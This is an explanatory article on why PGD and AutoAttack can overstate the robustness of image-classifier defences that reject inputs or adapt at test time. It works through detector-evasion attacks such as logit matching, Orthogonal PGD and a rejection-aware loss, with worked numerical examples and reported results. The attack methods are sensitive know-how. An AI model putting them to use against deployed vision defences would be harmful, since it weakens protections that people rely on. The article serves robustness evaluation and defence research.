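# Why PGD and AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of defences that reject inputs or adapt at test time

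## What robust accuracy measures, and how PGD and AutoAttack estimate it

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a faint pattern of noise changes a network's answer for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". The method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and takes little computation. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss (a number that is high when the model does badly on the correct label) with respect to each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with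 an average confidence of 97.6%.

Researchers have since proposed many defences, but it has been hard to tell which of them work. The usual test is to attack the defended model and count the images it still classifies correctly. This is a reasonable test for an ordinary classifier if the attack is good. But it can give badly wrong results for a defence that rejects suspicious images or retrains itself on the images it receives, because of what the count measures and how the two standard attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, estimate it.

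### Budgets, datasets and adversarial training

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with another, so evaluations fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

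Most of the literature uses two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "deer" and "ship". ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, appears less often because attacks on it take more computation. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two norms allow different kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range if the others stay the same.

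The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the results. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put this as a saddle-point problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, L the loss and θ the model's parameters. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The method lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under attack, while the best classifier without such training reaches 99.50% on clean images.

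### Robust accuracy, and why a weak attack flatters the model

Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the model makes no error under the worst allowed perturbation. If f(x) now stands for the label the model outputs, then over n test images

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the model labels the image correctly for every δ in the budget, including δ = 0, and 0 otherwise.

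Checking every δ is impossible, so an attack supplies one candidate per image. The minimum over all perturbations is at most the value at that candidate, so the accuracy under attack, averaged over the test set, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The errors an attack finds are real, but any it misses count as successes for the defence. An attack that returned every image unchanged, for example, would give the clean accuracy.

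Most defences come with only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how far it lies above the true value is usually unknown. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the true value exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that certified methods, which prove a lower bound, often fall far below the true value when the model was not trained with certification in mind. The two bounds are sometimes close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST classifier with a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and their attack gave an upper bound of 93.96%.

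### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

PGD looks for a bad perturbation by climbing the loss in small steps. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and P, the projection, moves the result to the nearest point that is still within ε of the original image and still a valid image.

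For example, an "image" might have three pixel values, 120, 64 and 3 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. After several steps, the attack might have reached 127, 60 and 1, where the gradient per level of brightness is 0.04, −0.002 and −0.03. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it adds 2 to the first value and subtracts 2 from the others, which gives 129, 58 and −1. The projection then returns the first value to 128, because 129 is nine levels from the original, and raises the third to 0, the lowest valid brightness. The second value is only six levels from its original, so it stays at 58. The new point is 128, 58, 0, and the loss has risen by approximately 0.04 × 1 + 0.002 × 2 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.074. The attack repeats this for perhaps 20 or 100 steps, often from a random starting point within the budget. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the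 gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation when it is longer than the budget.

PGD can fail to find adversarial inputs even when a model is not robust at all. Croce and Hein traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy can fail because of the scale of the model's raw scores, or logits. If the logits for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct, the model gives that class a probability of 0.98. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no decision, but the computer then rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.48% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, and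 0.00% under the same search with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune such things by hand. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found.
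2. APGD-T runs the same search towards each of nine likely wrong classes. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides one difference between logits by another, so that rescaling cancels out. In its simplest form the example above gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100.
3. FAB-T searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
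4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Each attack receives only the images that survived the earlier ones, so a single success by any attack counts against the model. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an adversarially trained network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After APGD-CE, 714 images survived, and APGD-T broke another 36. FAB-T and Square Attack broke none of the remaining 678, so the robust accuracy was 67.8%, yet these two attacks accounted for most of the roughly 6,700 forward and backward passes per image. Square Attack did help on a model whose defence hides its gradients, where it raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%.

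AutoAttack is known for lowering published estimates of robustness. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack still gives lower figures than plain PGD on newer models, though the gap is smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for both attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, and for eleven of its models, robust accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack.

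### What the attacker knows, and what the attack hands back

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. PGD and the first three parts of AutoAttack need this access. A black-box attack such as Square Attack uses only the model's outputs. A transfer attack computes perturbations on one model and submits them to a second, the target, which is useful when the target is slow or has no usable gradient.

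*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls an attack adaptive only if it makes explicit use of how the particular defence works. An attacker who knows every parameter can still run a non-adaptive attack by treating an unusual defence as an ordinary classifier. Even a white-box attacker does not know the defender's private randomness, meaning the random choices the defender makes after the attacker has committed to its inputs.

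Two of AutoAttack's output rules are harmless when the attacked model is also the one being evaluated, but cause problems when it is not. First, AutoAttack stops once the label flips and does nothing to increase the model's confidence in the wrong label. Second, when it finds no adversarial perturbation, it returns the original image by default, as it also does for images the model misclassified to begin with.

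Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) encountered both rules in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, when they tested a defence that adds a layer to a robust classifier. The layer's output is the solution of a differential equation. The static model, which is the classifier without this defence, had 53.9% robust accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack. When the researchers transferred AutoAttack's images from the static model to the defended one, accuracy was 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. But AutoAttack had failed on 539 of those images, so at least that many reached the defence unperturbed. The researchers then ran APGD on every clean image, had it keep maximising the loss, and transferred the results. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below that of the static model.

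### What RobustBench admits, and its best figures

RobustBench is the public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the leaderboard's standard tool. RobustBench excludes three kinds of model. Models with zero gradients give gradient-based attacks no direction in which to change the image. Randomised models can give the same image different labels on different runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. Models that run an optimisation loop during inference make the gradient through the whole defence very hard to compute, or require a great deal of computation to do so. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded these models because no standard attack worked reliably across them, and offered to lift the restrictions if one appeared.

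AutoAttack can overstate robustness even for the models that qualify. It prints a warning when Square Attack, which is black-box, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. A black-box attack should not do better than white-box ones, and if it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The model that prompted this rule had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.40%.

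For this reason the leaderboard has a second column, for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and it ranks the models by that column. These are CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
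| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same network with a differential-equation layer | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best figure is 73.71%, for a model published in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that model first in June, and in July Bunzel counted 98 robust models on this track, none newer than 2024. Bunzel names the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, which is correct for the AutoAttack column. MeanSparse adds an operator that suppresses small deviations in the network's internal features. An attack that replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers the figure to 73.10%, below that of the network without the operator, so AutoAttack ranks the two networks in the wrong order. The same happens with the differential-equation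 layer, which appears to add almost five points under AutoAttack but removes more than two under a transfer attack.

### Two assumptions

All the attacks described so far search for a δ within the budget that makes f(x + δ) a wrong label. This formulation is based on the assumptions that f stays the same whatever the attacker submits and always outputs a class label. PGD and AutoAttack treat the model as fixed and don't account for rejected inputs.

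A transductive defence breaks the first assumption. It learns or updates its model from the unlabelled test images that it must then label, usually a batch at a time. The attacker must choose the perturbations before that model exists, and they affect which model results. An attack computed against the model before the update may therefore miss errors that other perturbations would have caused.

A selective classifier may output "reject" instead of a label, for instance when its confidence falls below a threshold. The usual score, robust accuracy with rejection, counts rejecting a perturbed image as a success for the classifier. AutoAttack stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the image just across the decision boundary, where confidence tends to be low and rejection is likely.

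## How a reject option hides errors from attacks that only seek a wrong label

The rejector is the part of a selective classifier that decides when to withhold an answer. Many papers call it a detector because it is meant to detect adversarial inputs. Its criterion for rejecting an input determines what an attacker has to avoid.

### Kinds of rejector

The simplest rejector is a confidence threshold, usually on the highest class probability. It takes almost no compute, but it accepts any adversarial image that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, and even the one-step attack of 2014 produced many such images.

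Other defenders train a separate detector network, which takes the image or the classifier's internal activations as input. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a copy of the classifier to correctly label adversarial images. Their defence rejects an image if this copy assigns a low probability to the original classifier's label. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, train the classifier and a rejection function together, and note that such a function can reject inputs that a confidence threshold cannot.

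A consistency check runs the classifier several times, on noisy copies of the image or with random parts of the network switched off, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. This assumes that the classifier's output changes more easily on adversarial images than on clean ones. A version for speech recognition transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript.

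The last kind rejects inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. If r is the rejection radius and ⊥ stands for "reject", the defended classifier is

$$\hat f(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x')=f(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le r\\ \bot & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses this rule in a theoretical construction, with r equal to half the perturbation budget. Nobody can check every x′ for a neural network, so *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) has the defence run PGD around each input to look for a change of label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the margin, the difference between the two highest class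 scores. If a known constant limits how fast the scores change with the input, a small perturbation that changes the label cannot also produce a large margin. A defence that rejects every image whose margin is below the corresponding threshold will therefore catch every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker used.

### What counts as an error

Such a guarantee is easy to obtain if rejections are free, since a defence that rejects everything never gives a wrong answer. Tramèr rules this out in the definition of robust risk with detection:

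$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\Big]$$

Robust accuracy with rejection is one minus this risk. The first condition concerns the clean image, where only the correct label is acceptable, so a rejection counts as an error. The second concerns perturbed images, where either the correct label or ⊥ is acceptable. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the defence's output is acceptable on the clean image and under every perturbation in the budget. Rejecting an image that differs from a clean one by a trace of noise therefore does not count as an error.

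Counting clean rejections as errors can make a defence look much less robust. In one setting that Zhang and colleagues report, with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a detector caught at least 99% of adversarial images but also rejected 93.6% of clean ones, so its robust accuracy with rejection would be at most 6.4%. The same detector rejected 32.2% of clean images when used with an adversarially trained network, which has larger margins on those images.

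Evaluations can account for rejection in other ways. Kato and colleagues give each rejection a penalty c between 0 and ½, and each wrong label a penalty of 1. If c were 0, rejecting every input would minimise the penalty. If c were ½ or more, rejecting would never beat guessing in a two-class problem, because a random guess is wrong only half the time. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) fixes the coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier must answer, and minimises the errors on those inputs. Papers on detectors often report the true-positive rate (the share of adversarial images caught) at a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images. All of these figures still depend on the attack that produced the adversarial images.

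### Wrong and accepted

To beat a selective classifier, an attacker needs an input that the classifier labels wrongly and the defence accepts. Kato and colleagues note that an attacker who targets only the classifier and ignores the rejection function is weaker than one who targets both.

An example with single numbers instead of images shows how much this can matter. The test inputs are the twenty numbers ±0.1, ±0.2, ..., ±1.0, and the correct label is the sign. The classifier always gets the sign right, the defence rejects anything within 0.25 of zero, and the attacker may move each input by up to 1.

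Suppose the attack starts from 0.3 and moves left in steps of 0.1 until the label flips. It stops at −0.1, where the classifier's answer is wrong but the defence rejects the input, so the evaluation counts this as a success for the defence. The attack has used only 0.4 of its budget. Two more steps would have taken it to −0.3, which the defence accepts and labels negative. The attack can also reach −0.3 from every other input up to 0.7. From 0.8 it can get no further than −0.2, so the defence is robust there.

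| Clean inputs | Attack that stops on crossing zero | Attack that continues beyond 0.25 on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1, ±0.2 | Error: the defence rejects the clean input | Error |
| ±0.3 to ±0.7 | Finds no error | Error: wrong and accepted |
| ±0.8 to ±1.0 | Finds no error | No error exists |
| Robust accuracy with rejection | 80% | 30% |

The true figure is 30%. Without the reject option it would be at most 10%, because the attacker could flip every input except perhaps ±1.0. So rejection helps here, but by about 20 points, not 70. A wider band would help more, up to a point. With a rejection radius of 0.5, the defence is robust on ±0.6 to ±1.0, which gives 50%. With a radius of 1, it would catch every attack but also reject all twenty clean inputs, so it would score zero.

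Palumbo and colleagues found the same kind of gap on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with near-boundary rejection. Its robust accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack, 52.4% under PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and 45.8% under PGD with a loss that accounts for the rejector. AutoAttack is probably the weaker attack here because it stops when the label flips, while PGD keeps raising the loss and so tends to move away from the boundary. Another comparison in the same paper reports 63.4% for an adversarially trained model with rejection under the same rejection-aware loss, so the order of the three figures is more reliable than their exact values.

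### Detectors tested on attacks that ignored them

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2017, when Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from seven recent papers. They rebuilt the seven detectors that had no public code. They considered an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows its design but not its parameters, and one who knows everything.

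Their attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label, so they measured a defence by how much it increased the size of that perturbation. To attack a separate detector network, they combined it with the classifier into a single model with an eleventh class, "adversarial". The detector's logit is positive for inputs it classifies as adversarial, and the eleventh class's score is the classifier's highest logit multiplied by (1 + the detector's logit). If the classifier's highest logit is 10, a detector logit of 0.5 gives the eleventh class a score of 15, so the combined model outputs "adversarial". A detector logit of −0.5 gives it a score of 5, so the classifier's label stands. An attack that makes the combined model output a wrong digit has therefore fooled both networks.

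| Detector | Attack unaware of the detector | Mean ℓ2 distance under an aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.26, up from 2.05 |
| Separate network on the image, MNIST | 98% detected | 2.31, up from 2.05 |
| Separate network on inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% of clean images rejected | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Random switching-off of units (dropout), MNIST | 75% detected | 3.68, up from 2.05 |
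| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 1.1, about five times the undefended distance |

The aware attack succeeded on every image against the first two detectors, with only about 10% more distortion, even though both look excellent in the middle column. The attacker didn't need the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-class defence on separate halves of the MNIST training data, and images computed against one copy fooled the other 98% of the time.

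The third detector had caught 99% of images from simpler attacks in its designers' tests but caught only 81% here, so a strong enough attack can expose a weak detector even when the attacker doesn't know about it. Six of the ten defences did significantly worse in this test, the mildest one, than their designers had believed. One detector that worked on MNIST relied on the border pixels, which are almost always zero in natural MNIST digits. Typical attacks change these pixels, but an attacker who knows this can leave them alone. On CIFAR-10, the same detector found no difference between clean and adversarial images. Another detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were of its class, but 80% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 scored as more typical than the originals.

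The dropout detector was the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken, but the perturbations that defeated it on CIFAR-10 were still invisible to people.

Many later papers repeated the mistake. Tramèr surveyed 14 published detectors and found that the vast majority had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks. Such tests are still common. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports scores above 96% on CIFAR-10 for a detector trained and tested on the same family of attacks, and also tests whether training on white-box attacks carries over to black-box ones. These results show how well the detector recognises known attacks and their relatives, but not what happens when the attacker optimises against it.

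### Aware attacks that search badly

An attack that takes the detector into account can still overstate robustness if it misses inputs that are both misclassified and accepted. Carlini and Wagner's first such attack on a dropout-based detector added the detector as an eleventh class, as before, and the defence still caught 60% of the images. The attack struggled because the detector's score came from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance that score against the size of the perturbation. They then replaced the combined model with several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for one perturbation that made all of them output the same wrong label. If the copies agree, the detector measures little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would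 have credited the detector with a 60% detection rate against an attacker with complete knowledge.

By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested with some attacks that took the defence into account, and this second fault had become the main one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although most of the original papers had tried such attacks. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams confirmed the results. Five of the defences included a detection step.

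One of the five, *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and measures how far the predicted class's lead over the other classes falls. A clean image's lead might fall from 5 to 4.5, a drop of 0.5. PGD tends to produce extreme confidence, so a PGD image's lead might fall from 20 to 12, a drop of 8. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation ends near the boundary, where the lead might fall from 0.1 to −3, a drop of 3.1. The detector can flag the PGD image as too confident and the smallest-perturbation image as too fragile. *The Odds are Odd* also tested PGD averaged over the noise, which makes an image less fragile but does not reduce its excessive confidence, and reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

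Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal to matching the logits of a clean image from another class, so that the perturbed image's confidence would be ordinary as well. The defence detected 17% of these perturbed images, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise and more computation. When they also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the defence detected none, and the classifier was wrong every time. Against a generative classifier, a direct attempt to minimise the detector's score failed, but a similar attack that matched internal features instead of logits succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

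In another case the attack took the detectors into account but could target the wrong one. The defence has a detector for each of the ten classes, and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives a high enough score. The original attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. It could therefore raise the "dog" score of an image that the classifier now labelled "cat", which the defence would still reject. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into predicting that class, and then raised the score of the matching detector. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a version where the detectors themselves choose the label, it fell from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered the new figures by only about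 one percentage point, so they are probably close to the true values.

The most complicated of the original attacks had four terms in its loss and targeted a detector that requires an image to be stable under noise but close enough to the boundary for a few gradient steps to change its label. The four terms conflicted, and only one had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler method. They made a high-confidence adversarial image with PGD, then used binary search along the straight line between it and the original to find a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

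In the speech detector's own evaluation, the designers' attack often failed even with no limit on the perturbation. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace the recording. A corrected version of nearly the same attack always succeeded, and the median largest change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defence, and that AutoAttack does not apply directly to many detectors. Some newer papers have followed this advice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack their second network directly with three ℓ∞ methods, one of which refines AutoAttack's images against the detector. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector with each method. The detector did poorly, but much better than the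 confidence and feature-based detectors they attacked in the same way. Under an ℓ2 attack, 96% got past, but the detector had trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, and the ℓ2 limit of 3.0 was six times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

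## Attacks that search for wrong answers the defence accepts

PGD follows a single gradient, so an attacker who needs an input that is both misclassified and accepted has to combine the two goals.

### Adding the detector to the loss

The simplest way is to add them up. Let L be a loss that is low when the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label t, and let g be the detector's score, which is negative when the detector accepts the input. The attack then minimises

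$$L(x',t)+\lambda\,g(x')$$

within the perturbation budget, where the weight λ sets how much the detector counts.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) traces this formula to the earliest attacks, which looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. Gradient descent can't directly enforce a condition like "the label must change", so those attacks added it to the objective as a weighted term. PGD needs no weight because its only condition is that the perturbation stays within a fixed budget ε, which it enforces by projection. Attacking a detector requires a weight again, because there is no simple projection onto the set of images that the detector accepts.

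An image with only two pixel values shows why the weight is hard to choose. Suppose the classifier's loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 1) and the detector's score falls fastest in the direction (−2, 1). These partly conflict, since a step along either one makes the other goal worse. The combined loss moves the image along (3, 1) + λ(−2, 1):

| λ | Direction of the step | Fall in classifier loss | Fall in detector score |
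|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 7.5 | −2.5 (it rises) |
| 1.5 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | −5 (it rises) | 10 |

The last two columns give the rate of change for a very small step. A step makes progress on both goals only if the weight is between 1 and 2. Multiplying the detector's score by 100 would change none of its decisions, but the useful range would become 0.01 to 0.02. The gradients also change as the attack alters the image, so the range shifts, and in the worst case no single weight works for the whole attack.

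With a weight of 3, the attack would push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gave the correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", because the attack uses its budget on a condition it has already met. The evaluation then counts the image as a success for the defence, even if a better attack could have met both conditions.

### Orthogonal PGD

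Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight by working on one goal at a time. Their Selective PGD follows only the classifier's gradient until the label is t, then only the detector's, and returns to the classifier's if the label changes again. This prevents perturbation waste, but steps toward one goal may repeatedly undo progress on the other. In the example above, a step along (3, 1) lowers the classifier's loss by 10 but raises the detector's score by 5, and the next steps must reverse that increase.

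Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part of each step. If c is the direction that helps against the classifier and d the direction that helps against the detector, a step against the classifier follows

$$c_\perp = c-\frac{c\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

In the example, c · d = −5 and d · d = 5, so c⊥ = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). This step lowers the classifier's loss by 5 and, if it is small enough, leaves the detector's score unchanged. When the attack targets the detector, it swaps c and d and moves along (−0.5, 1.5), which lowers the detector's score by 2.5 and leaves the classifier's loss unchanged.

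Anyone implementing the attack should follow this description rather than the formula printed in the paper. On the usual reading of its notation, that formula only rescales the original gradient, so in this example it would give 1.5 times (3, 1). *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains a detector on adversarial images as a countermeasure, prints the formula in the same form.

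Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had broken before. The honeypot defence trains the classifier with planted patterns that attract gradient-based attacks, then flags images that produce activations similar to those the patterns produce. Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a copy that sees a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector looks for unnatural differences between neighbouring pixels. The first three detectors defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the steganalysis detector defended an ImageNet classifier.

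The table shows how often the attacks evaded the detector and made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, with the detector's threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. Forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
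| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, no detector offered any protection. The designers of the honeypot and dense-layer analysis defences confirmed the results for those defences. The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final classifier with a small differentiable neural network.

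Removing the conflict doesn't always help. Against dense-layer analysis at the smaller budget, the orthogonal version succeeded less than half as often as the selective one. An evaluator who ran only Orthogonal PGD would have concluded that the defence stopped 63% of attacks, when it stopped at most 17%. Bryniarski and colleagues themselves advise against using the method blindly.

### A loss for near-boundary rejection

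These attacks need a detector score with a useful gradient. A defence that rejects inputs near the decision boundary doesn't have one, because its own PGD search gives only a yes-or-no result, depending on whether it finds a different label.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, the later version of their 2023 paper, derive a loss for attacking such a defence. Let z be the perturbed input, y its correct label, h(z) the classifier's probabilities and r the rejection radius. The attack maximises

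$$L_{\text{REJ}}(z,y)=L_{\text{CE}}(h(z),y)+\lambda\,\|z-p(z)\|,\qquad p(z)=\arg\max_{\|z'-z\|\le r}\big[h_{(2)}(z')-h_{(1)}(z')\big]$$

where h₍₁₎ and h₍₂₎ are the highest and second-highest class probabilities.

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes the input towards a wrong label. The second measures how far z is from the decision boundary. The quantity in square brackets is zero on the boundary, where the top two classes tie, and negative elsewhere. It is −0.5 when the top two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, and −0.01 when they are 0.48 and 0.47. The attack finds p(z) by running a short PGD search that raises this quantity while staying within r of z.

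The search should stop at the boundary if the boundary is closer than r. Otherwise, it normally runs to the edge of the allowed region, at a distance of exactly r. The second term is therefore largest when the defence accepts z. This is only approximately true for images, because the boundary is a surface and some of the points where it crosses the region may also lie at distance r. The loss relies on the search stopping at a nearby crossing.

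The earlier example with single numbers shows both terms at work. The classifier outputs the sign, the defence rejects anything within 0.25 of zero, and the correct label here is "positive":

| z | Label | p(z) | Distance from z to p(z) | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Correct | 0.05 | 0.25 | Accepts |
| 0.1 | Correct | 0 | 0.1 | Rejects |
| −0.1 | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 | Rejects |
| −0.2 | Wrong | 0 | 0.2 | Rejects |
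| −0.3 | Wrong | −0.05 | 0.25 | Accepts |

Once the label is wrong, maximising the distance term helps the attack, because the distance grows as the input moves from −0.1 to −0.3, where it needs to go. While the label is still correct, moving from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the distance from 0.25 to 0.1, so maximising the term would keep the input away from the boundary it has to cross. Palumbo and colleagues therefore set λ to zero until the label flips.

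The attack also needs the gradient of the distance to p(z), which is itself the result of a search. Differentiating through every step of that search takes a lot of computation and didn't improve the results. Palumbo and colleagues instead treat p(z) as a constant during each step of the attack, so the gradient points away from it. This is reasonable if the boundary is smooth, because a small change in z then barely moves the boundary point the search finds.

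For each dataset, they tested the loss on one adversarially trained model with a reject option. On CIFAR-10, the budget was 8/255 and the rejection radius was a quarter of that. The attack ran for 100 steps, with ten steps of inner search each time it computed p(z).

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 59.2% | 98.0% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 52.4% | 97.7% |
| PGD with L_REJ, using cross-entropy in the inner search | 47.0% | 97.4% |
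| PGD with L_REJ | 45.8% | 97.3% |

The figures are robust accuracy with rejection, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack found about a quarter fewer errors than L_REJ. Most of the improvement over ordinary PGD came from including a rejection term, and the choice of inner search added only 1.2 points. On MNIST, the attacks differ by less than one point because the model made few errors under any of them.

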